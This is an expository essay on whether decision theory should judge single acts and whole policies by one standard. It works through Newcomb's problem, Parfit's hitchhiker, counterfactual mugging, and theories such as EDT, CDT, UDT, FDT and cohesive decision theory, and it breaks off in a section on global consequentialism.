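# Should decision theory be one theory, or do choosing acts and choosing policies need different ones?

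## Background: acts, policies and the cases that separate them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought rationally to choose among her options, given what she believes and wants. Most of the subject concerns single choices, but one can also look for the way of choosing that would serve an agent best across all the situations she might face. The two approaches nearly always agree. They differ in a small group of cases, most of them invented by philosophers, where the best way of choosing includes an act that looks like a plain mistake when the time comes to perform it. Theorists disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong in these cases.

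### Expected utility, causal and evidential

The standard view is that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that option.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she values passing at 1 and failing at −8. If she doesn't study, she values passing at 5, because she has had more fun, and failing at −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

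The probabilities in these sums must differ between the two options because studying bears on whether the student passes. A student who overlooked this could reason that she will either pass or fail, that if she passes she'd rather not have worked (5 is better than 1), that if she fails she'd also rather not have worked (−2 is better than −8), and that she therefore shouldn't work. Everyone agrees that this reasoning is mistaken, but theorists disagree about what it means for studying to "bear on" passing, and the two main answers define the two main theories.

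Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability:

EU_EDT(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is the act, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of doing *a* in state *s*, and P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act, or P(s and a) divided by P(a). The agent supposes she has just learned that she will do *a* and averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighting each by how likely its state would then be. The best act is the one with the highest average, which is the act she would most like to learn she will do.

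Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. It has several formulations, which agree in all but special cases. Weirich (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, includes a compact one by David Lewis:

EU_CDT(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a, K)

Each *K* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Her act does not influence which hypothesis is true, so the hypotheses have the same probabilities whichever act she is evaluating. Suppose the student thinks there is a 20% chance that she would pass whatever she did, a 70% chance that she would pass only if she studied, and a 10% chance that she would fail whatever she did. Studying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. These are the same numbers as before, because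 in this case studying is evidence of passing only by being a cause of it.

EDT and CDT can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both the urge to smoke and cancer. In Schwarz's toy version, smoking adds 1 to an agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. According to EDT, she should abstain, because the expected utility of smoking is −7 and that of abstaining is −2. According to CDT, she should smoke, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Most people agree with CDT here, though some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her urge to smoke already has evidence that she has the gene, and that smoking gives her no more.

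### Acts and policies

Both formulas rank acts: single options, taken at one moment of choice, in the light of what the agent then knows. If she has observed something, call it *x*, she works with probabilities that take *x* into account. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might observe. "Take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. (Authors also speak of plans, strategies and dispositions.)

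One can value a policy ex ante, that is, from the standpoint of an agent who has not yet made any of the observations. For a policy π that prescribes the act π(x) on observing *x*, the value is

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × EU(π(x), given x)

In the umbrella case, this adds nothing new, because the best policy is a list of the best acts for each forecast. The chance of a rainy forecast doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and how she fares on a rainy day depends on what she does that day. Each term of the sum is therefore independent of the others, so she maximizes the sum by maximizing each term.

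That argument assumes that the chance of observing *x* doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and that her payoff after *x* doesn't depend on what she would have done after some other observation. Both assumptions can fail when somebody can predict what she will do.

### Newcomb's problem

The oldest of the prediction cases comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The small one is transparent and holds $1,000. The large one is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the large box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor put the million in the large box if and only if he expected her to take that box alone. He has since left, and the agent knows all this. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use to compare theories, his predictions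 are right 99% of the time. Let utility go by dollars. The payoffs are:

| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT conditions on her own act. If she one-boxes, the large box is full with probability 0.99; if she two-boxes, with probability 0.01. So:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
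- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box. The predictor could be much less accurate, since with these stakes EDT favours one-boxing whenever his accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

An agent who follows CDT treats the contents of the large box as fixed, since nothing she does now can change them. If *p* is her probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and left the large box empty.

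Philosophers have argued over the case for more than fifty years. Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. In support of two-boxing, Schwarz imagines a friend who helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in the large one, and has the agent's interests at heart. Whether that box is empty or full, the friend will advise taking both. The agent can work this out without hearing the advice, and it seems perverse to ignore someone who knows all the facts and wishes her well.

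In this problem, what CDT recommends depends on when it is applied. Suppose that, before the predictor begins to study the agent, she is offered a device that will bind her to take one box. Installing it would *cause* him to expect one-boxing, with 99% reliability, so under CDT she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it, the difference between expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000. But if she has no such device and is already standing before the boxes, CDT recommends taking both. EDT recommends one-boxing both before and after the prediction. Its recommendation shifts in the same way only if the agent can see into the large box.

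### The transparent version

Yudkowsky and Soares use Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. The predictor put it in the large box if and only if he expected her to take only that box if she saw it full. His decision does not depend on what she would do if she saw it empty.

She might see either of two things, and she can respond to each in two ways, so there are four possible policies. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever policy she has. The ex ante values of the policies are then as follows.

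| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the small box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

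The best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is full and to take it when the large one is empty. The extra $10 over the second row comes from the rare occasions when the predictor misjudges the agent. An agent who could settle her policy before the prediction would choose the first row whether she reasoned by CDT or EDT, because her policy at that stage is both a cause of the prediction and evidence about it.

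Once the agent sees that the box is full, she can take both boxes for $1,001,000 or leave the small one and get $1,000,000. The probability that the box is full is now 1 whatever she does, so CDT and EDT both favour taking both boxes, by $1,000. The conflict therefore comes from the failure of the first premise above, not from the dispute over causes and evidence: how likely she is to see a full box depends on what she would do if she saw one. Judged ex ante, being someone who would leave the small box is worth nearly a million dollars more, but its effect on the likelihood of seeing a full box no longer matters at the moment of choice.

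Many of those who find this case too contrived to care about react quite differently to a story by Derek Parfit that has the same structure. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment, but she is a very good judge of whether the hitchhiker would pay, and she will drive off if she thinks not. Being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. Her payoffs are −$1,000 for a ride that she pays for, $0 for a ride that she doesn't pay for, and −$1,000,000 for being left in the desert. These are the payoffs in the transparent problem minus $1,001,000, provided that the agent there takes the small box whenever the large one is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that many people think the hitchhiker should pay and the agent with the two full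 boxes should take both. It is hard to see how both opinions could be right, unless the difference is a moral one about gratitude or keeping one's word.

### The coin toss

In the transparent problem, the agent who leaves the small box still gets a million dollars. There is a third case in which an agent is asked to pay and gets nothing in return if she does. *You're Not One "You"*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the smallest version. Someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent to pay $1. On heads, he gives her $2, but only if a practically infallible predictor says that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and she must decide whether to pay.

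Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. The policy of refusing is worth nothing, since she neither pays nor receives anything, so paying is the better policy. But once she has seen the coin land tails, paying costs her $1, refusing costs her nothing, and neither choice will bring her the $2, which she could have received only on heads. According to both CDT and EDT, she should refuse.

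The chance of tails is one half whatever her policy is. This time the second premise fails, because what she gets on heads depends on what she would do on tails. If the predictor has accuracy *r* on both payers and refusers, the paying policy is worth 0.5 × (2r − 1) dollars and the refusing policy is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − r), so paying is the better policy whenever he is right more than 75% of the time.

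The original version of the case, in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), used larger sums. The agent is asked for $100 on tails, against $10,000 on heads, so paying is worth $4,950 ex ante. She hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so she never had a chance to promise to pay or to sign a contract that would punish her for refusing. "Ex ante" here refers to the beliefs she would have had about the game before learning how the toss came out, not to a time when she actually deliberated about it. Someone who thinks the agent should keep to plans she has actually made therefore has no reason yet to think she should pay Nesov's $100.

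### Two theories that start from policies

Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of cases like these. Wei Dai gave the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and applied it at once to Nesov's coin. The central idea is that the agent does not first revise her beliefs in the light of what she sees and then choose. She chooses the policy that is best by her prior beliefs, and then does what it prescribes for whatever she observes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

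EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where *E* ranges over the ways the world might run and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to *E* on the supposition that *f* is her policy. She finds the policy with the highest value, f\*, and on observing *X* she performs f\*(X). Observations select an entry from the policy and do nothing else. So she pays on tails, and she leaves the small box when she sees the large one full.

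In Dai's original formulation, the agent chose only the act for the observation at hand, on the assumption that logical ties between its instances would coordinate their acts. He found in 2010 that they might not. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and gives each of them $10 if they pick different letters, A or B, without talking to each other. Each copy reasons in the same way from its own number and sees no reason to favour either letter, so both may well pick A. An agent who chooses the entire policy can choose "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", which both copies then follow.

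Followers of functional decision theory (FDT), developed by Yudkowsky and Soares, choose as if they were fixing the output of their own decision function wherever anyone computes or predicts it. A follower of CDT evaluates an act by imagining that her physical act changes, along with everything it causes, while the rest of the world stays fixed. A follower of FDT instead imagines a change in the output of her decision function and in everything that depends on that output, including a prediction made yesterday. Faced with the full transparent box, she reasons that if her function returned "take both" on seeing a full box, the predictor would very likely have foreseen this and left the box empty. So she leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million. She would also pay on tails. The formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper ranks acts, but they prefer a version that ranks policies, as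 UDT does. They admit that nobody yet has a general method for working out what depends on a decision function's output, and they consider this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### One question or two

If we compare the acts available to the agent in front of the full box, taking both boxes wins by $1,000. If we compare policies ex ante, under the best policy she leaves the small box here, and that policy beats always taking both by $979,010. Both calculations are correct. The dispute is over whether one of the verdicts is still wrong about what it is rational for her to do, or whether the two verdicts answer different questions.

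On the unity view, a single theory should evaluate both acts and policies, and its verdicts on them should not conflict. In UDT and FDT, the policy, or the decision function, determines the right act, which prevents conflict and means that an agent who takes both boxes has chosen badly. A theorist might instead judge each act on its own merits but look for a better account of those merits, on which the best acts together make up the best policy.

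On the split view, which act is best and which policy is best are separate questions, and both answers can be correct. Weirich describes a version available to causal decision theorists. They can grant that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and still maintain that one-boxing itself is irrational. A more recent forum essay, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, proposes using "decision theory" for the question of what to choose and "commitment theory" for the question of how to bind one's future self. In the case with two full boxes, a theorist who holds the split view can say that the agent is right to take both, and that before the predictor examined her, she would have done well to become someone who would take only one.

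## The case for one theory that settles both acts and policies

The split theorist's two verdicts on the full boxes are consistent, but defenders of the unity view find the combination odd. The split theorist advises an agent to become someone who leaves the small box, but if she takes that advice and leaves the $1,000, the split theorist says she has made a mistake. Defenders of the unity view think that if a way of choosing is the best one to have, the choices it leads to can't be irrational.

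A theory built on this idea must differ from ordinary CDT or EDT in what the agent ranks, in the beliefs she uses to rank it, or in what she takes to depend on her choice.

### Rational dispositions and resolute choice

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep agreements even when they could gain by breaking them. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act that is best for her at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those she expects to cooperate in return, even if she could do better by cheating them. Since people can often tell, though not perfectly, which kind they are dealing with, straightforward and constrained maximisers get different opportunities.

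Suppose, with invented figures, that two people who meet each gain 5 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 10. Half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakenly cooperates 20% of the time, and the other does not. In every other case, nobody cooperates. Constrained maximisers then average 4.2 with their own kind and 0.8 with the other kind, or 2.5 overall. Straightforward maximisers average 2.8 with constrained ones and 1 with their own kind, or 1.9 overall. If people were worse at reading each other, so that the percentages were 60 and 40, straightforward maximisers would do better, averaging 2.8 overall against 2.0 for constrained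 ones.

Gauthier claims that in such cases a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility from her choices as with any other disposition. He also claims that an act expressing a rational disposition is itself rational, even if another act open to her would have been better for her. So he still tells people to maximise utility, but in choosing a disposition rather than in choosing each act. A causal decision theorist can accept the first claim whenever dispositions affect how others treat the agent. A split theorist rejects the second claim.

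A disposition to carry out one's threats may be worth having, because others will seldom defy them. If someone does, the second claim implies that it is rational to carry out the threat, however ruinous that has become. This troubled Gauthier himself, and in "Assure and Threaten" (1994) he narrowed his view. It is rational to go on with a plan only if, when the time comes, the agent can expect to do better by going on with it than she would have done had she never adopted it. Parfit's hitchhiker passes this test, since being in the city and $1,000 poorer is much better than being in the desert. Someone whose threat has failed does not pass, and neither does someone who resolved to pay in the coin-toss game and then sees tails, because paying would leave her $1 down and she would have lost nothing without the resolution. The later Gauthier thus gives up the policy that is best ex ante in the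 cases where following it has turned out to be a losing gamble.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is about sequences of choices. On the usual approach, an agent who reaches a later choice considers only the options still open to her, as she would if her life had begun at that point. McClennen calls this assumption separability, and he drops it. He thinks that what it is rational for her to do at a later choice can depend on the plan she brought to it.

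McClennen's distinction between "sophisticated" and "resolute" agents applies to the hitchhiker. A sophisticated hitchhiker foresees that she won't pay once she is in the city, and treats her future refusal as a fact she must work around. Unless she can find a device that will force her to pay, she will probably die. A resolute hitchhiker plans to accept the ride and pay for it, and on arrival she pays because that was the plan, so she needs no such device. McClennen argues that resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones by the standards of their own preferences, so rationality can't require agents to be merely sophisticated. A split theorist will agree that resolution is a useful trait but deny that this gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay once she is safe.

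Resoluteness can't support a single theory in every case, because an agent can only be resolute about a plan it has made, and the agent in Nesov's coin-toss case never made a plan.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a rule that doesn't need an earlier plan. He arrives at it through a case with no predictor, which Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, finishing within two minutes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4 and so on to her, in proportion to their size. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Eve believes that taking one piece has no bearing on whether she takes the others. A single piece can't make the difference between a finite and an infinite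 number, so each time she is better off accepting. She accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Had she stopped after the first hundred, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. She can foresee that following either CDT or EDT will get her expelled.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend the ordinary theory. If Eve could bind herself in advance to take only the first hundred pieces, the theory would let her do it, so they blame her misfortune on her inability to bind herself. Meacham finds this unconvincing. An Eve who can bind herself has more options, and so faces a different decision problem. Her doing well in that problem has no bearing on how well the theory guides her in the one she actually faces. The defence would be stronger if no rule could keep an unbound agent out of trouble, so Meacham sets out to construct a rule that can.

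The rule is to do what you would have bound yourself to do at the start, had you been able to. Formally, an agent values a policy π at

CoEU(π) = Σ ic(w : π) × iu(w)

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, ic(w : π) is her *initial* degree of belief in *w* on the supposition that she follows π, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gives to *w*. She then performs whatever act the highest-valued policy assigns to her present situation. (If no policy is highest, as with the apple, one that comes close enough will do.) Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory. It changes both the thing an agent ranks and the beliefs by which she ranks it. What she has learned still matters to what she does, because it determines which entry of the policy applies to her. But it no longer affects which policy is best. In Nesov's case she pays, because by her initial beliefs the coin was as likely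 to land heads as tails. The theory is close to UDT, though it makes no use of decision functions.

It is not obvious what an agent's initial beliefs are. Meacham considers defining them as the first beliefs she ever had, but sees no reason to give those such authority. He prefers something like the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. In a variant of the theory, the agent averages over what she now thinks her initial beliefs might have been and uses her present utilities, so the rule depends only on her current state of mind.

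Several people raised a natural objection with him: why should someone act on what seemed reasonable by her initial beliefs when she has better ones now? He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the objection presupposes the ordinary theory. He thinks we should judge a rule by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't answer the split theorist's worry. An agent who knows that the coin landed tails can agree that paying was part of a good policy and still ask why she should now give any weight to the possibility of heads.

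Meacham himself points to a different problem. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar expects to drink if she goes there. Her best policy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. The theory evaluates a policy by its value to someone who sticks to it, so her expectation that she will drink makes no difference. Meacham offers the theory mainly as proof that an agent who can't bind herself need not end up badly off, and he allows that the ordinary theory may still be the best one overall.

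The formula is also incomplete, because the colon in ic(w : π) stands for "on the supposition that", which evidential and causal theorists will read differently. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem made his prediction before the agent was born. As Meacham notes, a causal decision theorist would then take both boxes even if she could bind herself at the beginning of her life, since nothing she does can affect the prediction. Moving the evaluation back to the start of her life is therefore not enough, and one also needs a view about what depends on a choice.

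### One rule for three problems

Followers of FDT revise that part of the ordinary theory. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both compute it. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down what one of the calculators displays. Mere coincidence doesn't count as subjunctive dependence. Both calculators might happen to be pink, for example, but if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

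A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. The difference from CDT comes out if we put the two rules side by side, leaving out some of the inputs to the decision function:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

Here V is utility, E is its expected value, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to some value, adjusts everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. In CDT the variable is the agent's physical act. In FDT it is the output of her decision function given *x*, so accurate predictions of that output are downstream too.

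In Newcomb's problem, this gives the two options the same expected payoffs as in EDT, so a follower of FDT takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a version of the smoking case in which a lesion takes the place of the gene. Of those who have the lesion, 99% get a fatal cancer, against 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. With a change of labels, a follower of EDT can reuse her calculation from Newcomb's problem, so she abstains. But a lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning. Changing the output of the agent's decision function leaves the probability of cancer where it was, so a follower of FDT smokes. (The full model is more awkward. Because the lesion works through the agent's desires, it needs separate decision functions for people with it and people without it, and she can't tell which one she is running.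 If she has the lesion with probability *p*, smoking comes out ahead by p × $1,000.)

Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent couldn't both take one box and smoke. In each problem, something beyond her influence has already fixed whether she gets the million, and she decides only whether to take a further thousand. In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two contracts. One binds her to take one box, starting before the prediction, and the other binds her not to smoke, starting before the cancer spreads. She will accept the first and reject the second. So even by CDT's standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters.

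Unlike the agents in the other two problems, the hitchhiker knows the outcome of the prediction when she chooses, because she is already in the city. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision function returned "pay" for someone in the city. With a 99% reliable driver, she would have a 99% chance of getting a ride and losing $1,000, and a 1% chance of being left behind, for an expected value of 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. If the function returned "refuse", she would have a 99% chance of being left behind and an expected value of −$990,000, so she pays.

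| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Hitchhiker in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Smoke | Refuse |
| EDT | Take one box | Abstain | Refuse |
| FDT | Take one box | Smoke | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking case is a poor test, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. They prefer a case with a blackmailer who never lies. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The blackmailer, a perfect predictor, finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask her for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. When the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house is sound, so a follower of EDT pays, even though paying has no influence on the termites. If the probability of termites is *p*, a policy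 of paying has an expected cost of p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of p × $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse, so this time CDT agrees with the best policy and EDT does not.

### Why act as one would have precommitted?

These verdicts support a single theory only if it makes sense for an agent to choose as FDT requires. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. Precommitment takes foresight and often money, and it would be strange if rationality required either for a result that people could get just by acting as though they had precommitted. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent shouldn't expect to be worse off for receiving information. A follower of EDT who is about to face the transparent boxes would pay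 for a blindfold, but a follower of FDT wouldn't, because seeing the million doesn't change what she does. The two give most weight to the claim that followers of FDT get more utility, and they also count in its favour that, unlike CDT, it doesn't imply that its followers should abandon it.

A split theorist denies the first of these steps. A commitment made in advance causes the predictor to fill the large box, but an act performed after he has left does not. In her view, the two don't need the same justification just because they would look the same to an onlooker.

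The traditional argument for this point appeals to dominance. Whatever is in the large box, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, which is how followers of CDT already think about options. If one instead holds fixed the tie between the act and the prediction, taking one box dominates. Each theory has its own dominance principle, so dominance can't be a neutral test. I think this is right, but it only removes an argument for CDT and doesn't show what we should hold fixed.

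A follower of FDT must also imagine logical impossibilities. If her function returns "take one box" for a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, and imagining it returning something else is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT is in a similar position if the world is deterministic, since only one act is then physically possible and the agent must imagine performing others. The parallel holds up to a point, but causal theorists have a worked-out account of what changes when one imagines a different act, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nobody has one for imagining a different output.

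### Whether the agent updates

Theories that let an agent's choice fix the output of a computation differ over what she does with her observations. In Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (2010), she first updates her beliefs on what she has seen, then chooses as if settling what her computation returns. That is enough for the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which she sees nothing relevant, but not for the coin-toss game. Once she has updated on tails, she gives heads no probability, so she thinks no output of her computation can earn her the $2, and she refuses to pay. A follower of UDT pays, because she never updates in choosing a policy.

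It takes some care to classify FDT as published. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent who follows it responds to an observation by changing which variable she intervenes on. If she sees a full box, she considers the output of her function for the input "full", and if she sees an empty one, the output for "empty". She doesn't discard the possibilities that her observation rules out. In the transparent problem, she therefore values leaving the small box at $990,010, which includes the 1% chance of finding the large box empty, even though she can see that it is full. In one place, Yudkowsky and Soares do write the observation into the formula as a condition, but their arithmetic ignores it, and has to, because otherwise taking both boxes would come out ahead by $1,000.

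So FDT as used in the calculations is much closer to UDT than to timeless decision theory. The published rule still differs from UDT because it ranks acts rather than policies, which matters in cases like Dai's two numbered copies.

The disagreement over updating matters at least as much to the unity view as the one over dependence. Suppose an agent recognises every logical connection between herself and her predictors but updates before she chooses. If the coin lands tails, she will still conclude that the best act is to refuse and that the best policy was to pay. Agents who follow UDT or cohesive decision theory avoid this conflict, but they pay when they are certain to get nothing in return.

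### Judging acts by what depends on them

So far, the theories that close the gap do so by letting the choice of policy partly determine the choice of act. In *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* (2020), Greene and Levinstein propose an alternative in moral theory. In their example, Molly thinks it would be better for everyone if Stephen won the election, but one vote is very unlikely to decide it, and getting to the polls is a nuisance. Act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative, seems to let her stay at home. Many people would want to ask her what would happen if everyone did that.

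Rule consequentialists respond by evaluating rules first and judging acts by the rules, much as Gauthier judges them by dispositions. It is difficult to say which rules to use. On Brad Hooker's influential version, they are the ones that would have the best expected results if 90% of each new generation internalised them. He can't make it 100%, because there would then be no offenders, and the ideal rules wouldn't cover how to deter them. But 90% seems arbitrary, and later writers have proposed averaging over every possible level of acceptance, using the level at which a code does best, or asking which code it would be best to teach. Greene and Levinstein complain that, with these repairs, the theory no longer addresses the question that prompted it. Molly wants to know what would happen if people like her stayed at home today, not what would happen if the next generation were taught to do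 so.

Greene and Levinstein think the decision theory needs to change. They compare this to how consequentialists once dealt with uncertainty. The principle "Do what will probably turn out best" fails when a doctor has a drug that will probably cure a patient's rash but might kill him. One can patch the principle and then find a counterexample to the patch. Expected utility theory replaced the patches with a general method and kept acts as the thing to evaluate. Greene and Levinstein hope to do the same for "what if everyone did that?" by taking into account what they call algorithmic dependencies (roughly, dependencies between the outputs of different agents' decision procedures). If enough of Stephen's supporters decide as Molly does, the effects of their votes bear on what she should do.

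CDT leaves these dependencies out. Followers of EDT take Molly's fellow voters into account, but they would also buy useless vitamins after learning that a genetic predisposition makes people both healthy and inclined to take vitamins. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own voting example, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If all ten know that they all follow FDT, each of them votes, though not out of altruism.

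This form of the unity view is attractive because it doesn't need the principle that an act can inherit its rightness from something else. Critics of rule consequentialism ask why anyone should follow a good rule when breaking it would do more good. On this view, breaking it would not do more good once we count everything that depends on the act. The verdict in Molly's case then depends largely on how similar her reasoning is to that of other voters. This similarity is stipulated in the example with ten voters, but in a real election she could only guess at it. Counting more dependencies also doesn't settle whether she should update her beliefs. If she used her updated beliefs in the coin-toss game, she would still refuse to pay on tails.

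### One standard for people and machines

Some defenders of FDT argue more generally that the same standards of good decision-making apply to people and machines. They reject the suggestion that philosophers and computer scientists are asking different questions, the former about what makes a choice rational and the latter about what sort of decision-maker to build. Arithmetic is the same for people and calculators, they argue, even though the two use different methods, and it would be surprising if good decisions were different in a brain and in a machine. They also see no deep difference between a person who builds a machine to decide for her, a machine that builds another machine, and a person who improves her own habits of thought. In each case, one reasoner hands a decision to another, so the same standards should apply.

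Defenders of a single theory also have an explanation for the strange verdicts that CDT and EDT give in unfamiliar cases. They think that if a theory works well in everyday life but badly when there are copies or predictors, we have probably misunderstood something basic about choice, and everyday cases hid the mistake.

In an old story, for example, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, in whichever city Death has predicted he will be. The prediction is perfect, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if he follows CDT, he has a reason to flee when he expects to stay, and a reason to stay once he expects to flee. If he is then offered, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, he declines it, even though it would give him an even chance of survival, which he values at $1,000,000. He declines because he treats Death's location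 as independent of his choice when he evaluates each city, and on that basis he already seems to have at least an even chance, though he knows he is going to die.

A split theorist can agree that the same standards apply to brains and machines, and that the Death case shows CDT is mistaken about acts, without being committed to judging acts by policies. She denies that having one standard for every reasoner means having one answer to every question about a reasoner. The comparison with arithmetic may even favour her. If an eccentric offered a million dollars to anyone whose calculator gave 7337 for 6288 + 1048, it would be sensible to build such a calculator, even though the correct answer would still be 7336.

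The split theorist's opponents will say that this comparison fails. We can tell that 7336 is correct without asking what anyone gains by saying so, but they see no standard for choices that is independent of how well an agent gets what she wants. If leaving the small box is part of the way of choosing that serves an agent best, they ask what else could make it wrong. The split theorist answers that taking both boxes would get the agent $1,000 more in the situation she is actually in.

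## The case that acts, policies and agents raise different questions

Theorists who accept both verdicts on the full boxes do so for different reasons. Some apply a single standard to acts, dispositions and many other things, and conclude that the best act doesn't always come from the best disposition. Others distinguish what makes a choice rational from how an agent should choose. Still others think that "decision theory" has become the name of several fields. These positions are compatible, but they rest on different arguments and face different objections.

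### One standard for many things

The first position comes from ethics. Act consequentialists judge acts by their consequences. Global consequentialists judge everything that way, including rules and motives. Ord finds four approaches to global consequentialism in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, in the work of Parfit, Pettit and Smith, Kagan, and Feldman. Thornley explains in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?* that, on the purest version, even climates and eye colours can be right or wrong. More moderate versions judge only acts and such things as motives and decision procedures in this way. A set of motives is then right for someone to have if and only if her having it has at least as much expected value as her having any other.

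Thornley adapts an example from Thomson. Sarah, a doctor, kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. Nobody will ever find out, and the victim has no family or friends. An act consequentialist will say Sarah acted rightly, and if only acts can be right or wrong, there seems to be nothing more to say. A global consequentialist can add that she has the wrong motives. Someone ruthless enough to do this will probably do harm in ordinary situations, so it would be better overall if Sarah were compassionate, even though she might then have let the five patients die.

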